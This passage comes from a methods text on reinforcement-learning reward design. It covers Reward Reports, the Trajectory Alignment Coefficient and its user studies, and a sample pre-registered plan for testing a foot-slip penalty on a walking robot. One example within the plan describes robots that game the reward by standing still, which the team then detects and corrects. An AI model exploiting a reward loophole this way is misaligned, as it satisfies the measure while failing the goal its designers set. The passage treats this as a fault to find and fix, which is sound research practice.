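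The format has seen modest use. Gilbert and colleagues wrote example reports themselves for a game-playing system, a film recommender, a traffic simulation and Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the last with help from its designers. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) invited researchers to a workshop to write more. In *Deep RL Course documentation*, Lambert teaches the format to students and asks the public to help document companies' systems, although outsiders can't supply a company's tuning history.

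*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) expressed the hope that Reward Reports would eventually form part of official certification. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) presents them as an example of how to document AI after release. The developers' project page still lists basic open questions, including how well the format suits different applications.

### Checking a reward before training

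Declaring a reward in advance would be less risky if designers could find its faults without training on it. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person compares several recorded or imagined attempts at the task and says which are better. The designer then calculates the return of each attempt under the proposed reward and checks whether the two orderings agree:

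coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs tied only under the reward, and Y is the number tied only for the person. This measure adds an adjustment for ties to Kendall's tau, which Booth and colleagues used to compare rankings of rewards.

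Suppose a self-driving car's reward gives a return of 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that drives safely 90% of the time and crashes otherwise has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward therefore ranks this policy above staying parked, while most people would prefer to stay parked. The designer can find this serious fault without training anything. These four options form six pairs, and the reward ranking matches people's preferences on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

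Muslimani and colleagues tested the score on 11 practitioners, who chose between pairs of rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. Participants picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% when they also saw the coefficients. Adding a chart of the rankings raised this to 95%. However, the researchers had used the task metric to produce the "expert" ranking behind the coefficients, and judged the trained agents by the same metric. A real expert's ranking would probably be a less reliable guide.

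In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of tuning eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft landing on a pad. Agents trained on the rewards from the six who saw the coefficient landed on the pad 63% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the five who didn't see it. The six also found the work less demanding.

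With groups this small, the result is only suggestive. The standard error for the group without the coefficient is 20 points, which is possible only if one of its five participants had nearly all the group's success. One or two more successes in that group would have closed much of the gap.

Participants with the coefficient still changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 without it. That led the researchers to develop a version in which a program learns the reward from the comparisons. The coefficient therefore doesn't end reward tuning, and someone who makes 44 changes to improve agreement on a few recorded attempts can overfit to them. The coefficient also can't detect a loophole that doesn't appear in those attempts, and a reward that ranks every attempt correctly may still be hard for a particular algorithm to learn from. It is best used for discarding bad rewards with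 little computation before the search begins.

### A declaration for a walking robot

Suppose a team thinks that a penalty for slipping feet helps a simulated four-legged robot learn to walk. This is a causal claim about one reward term, so the robot without the penalty needs its own tuned reward. A complete declaration could look like this:

| Item | Commitment |
|---|---|
| Claim | The penalty raises the success rate of this robot when it learns with the algorithm PPO |
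| Task metric | Share of 200 attempts in which the robot walks 20 meters in 30 seconds without falling, using the final checkpoint |
| Pilot runs | 30 with the penalty and 30 without, all listed with their scores |
| Search limit | 40 rewards with the penalty, three seeds each |
| Baseline's tuning budget | 40 rewards without the penalty, three seeds each |
| Choice of reward | Retrain the best three of each kind on ten new seeds and keep the one with the highest average |
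| Confirmatory runs | 63 with each chosen reward, on seeds computed from a public random number published after the choice |
| Support for the claim | The 95% confidence interval for the difference lies above zero |
| Held-out tasks | Two kinds of terrain that another laboratory picks after the choice, with 20 runs per reward on each |
| Amendments | Allowed until the random number appears, with the date, the reason, the results already seen and equal extra attempts for both kinds of reward |

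After the pilots, the plan takes 506 training runs of two hours each, or about 42 days on one machine. The 63 confirmatory runs per reward come from the earlier calculation for a 5-point gap. By the same calculation, with 20 runs on each new terrain the team could reliably detect only differences of about 9 points or more, so it should make a weaker claim about other terrains or do more runs.

The team should also say what it will do if the best weight is at the edge of the range it searched, since a better one may lie just outside. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* excludes cases from its main analysis when the best learning rate is at the edge of the range searched. The team could instead widen the range and give both kinds of reward ten more attempts.

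Suppose that halfway through the search, several robots learn to stand still because this keeps their feet from slipping. The team files an amendment with a video and adds a term for forward speed to both kinds of reward. It then makes ten more attempts with each kind, which adds 60 runs, and keeps the failed robots in the published record.

If the team notices a fault in the reward only after the random number appears, it finishes the confirmatory runs and reports them. It can then correct the reward and start again with a new declaration and new seeds. If the task metric is at fault, for example because it counts a robot sliding on its belly as walking, the team reports the results under both the old and corrected metrics.

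Suppose the experiment runs as planned and the robots with the penalty succeed 3 percentage points more often, with a confidence interval from −0.5 to 6.5. Even if its best robot walks very well, the team then has to report that the experiment did not establish a benefit from the penalty.
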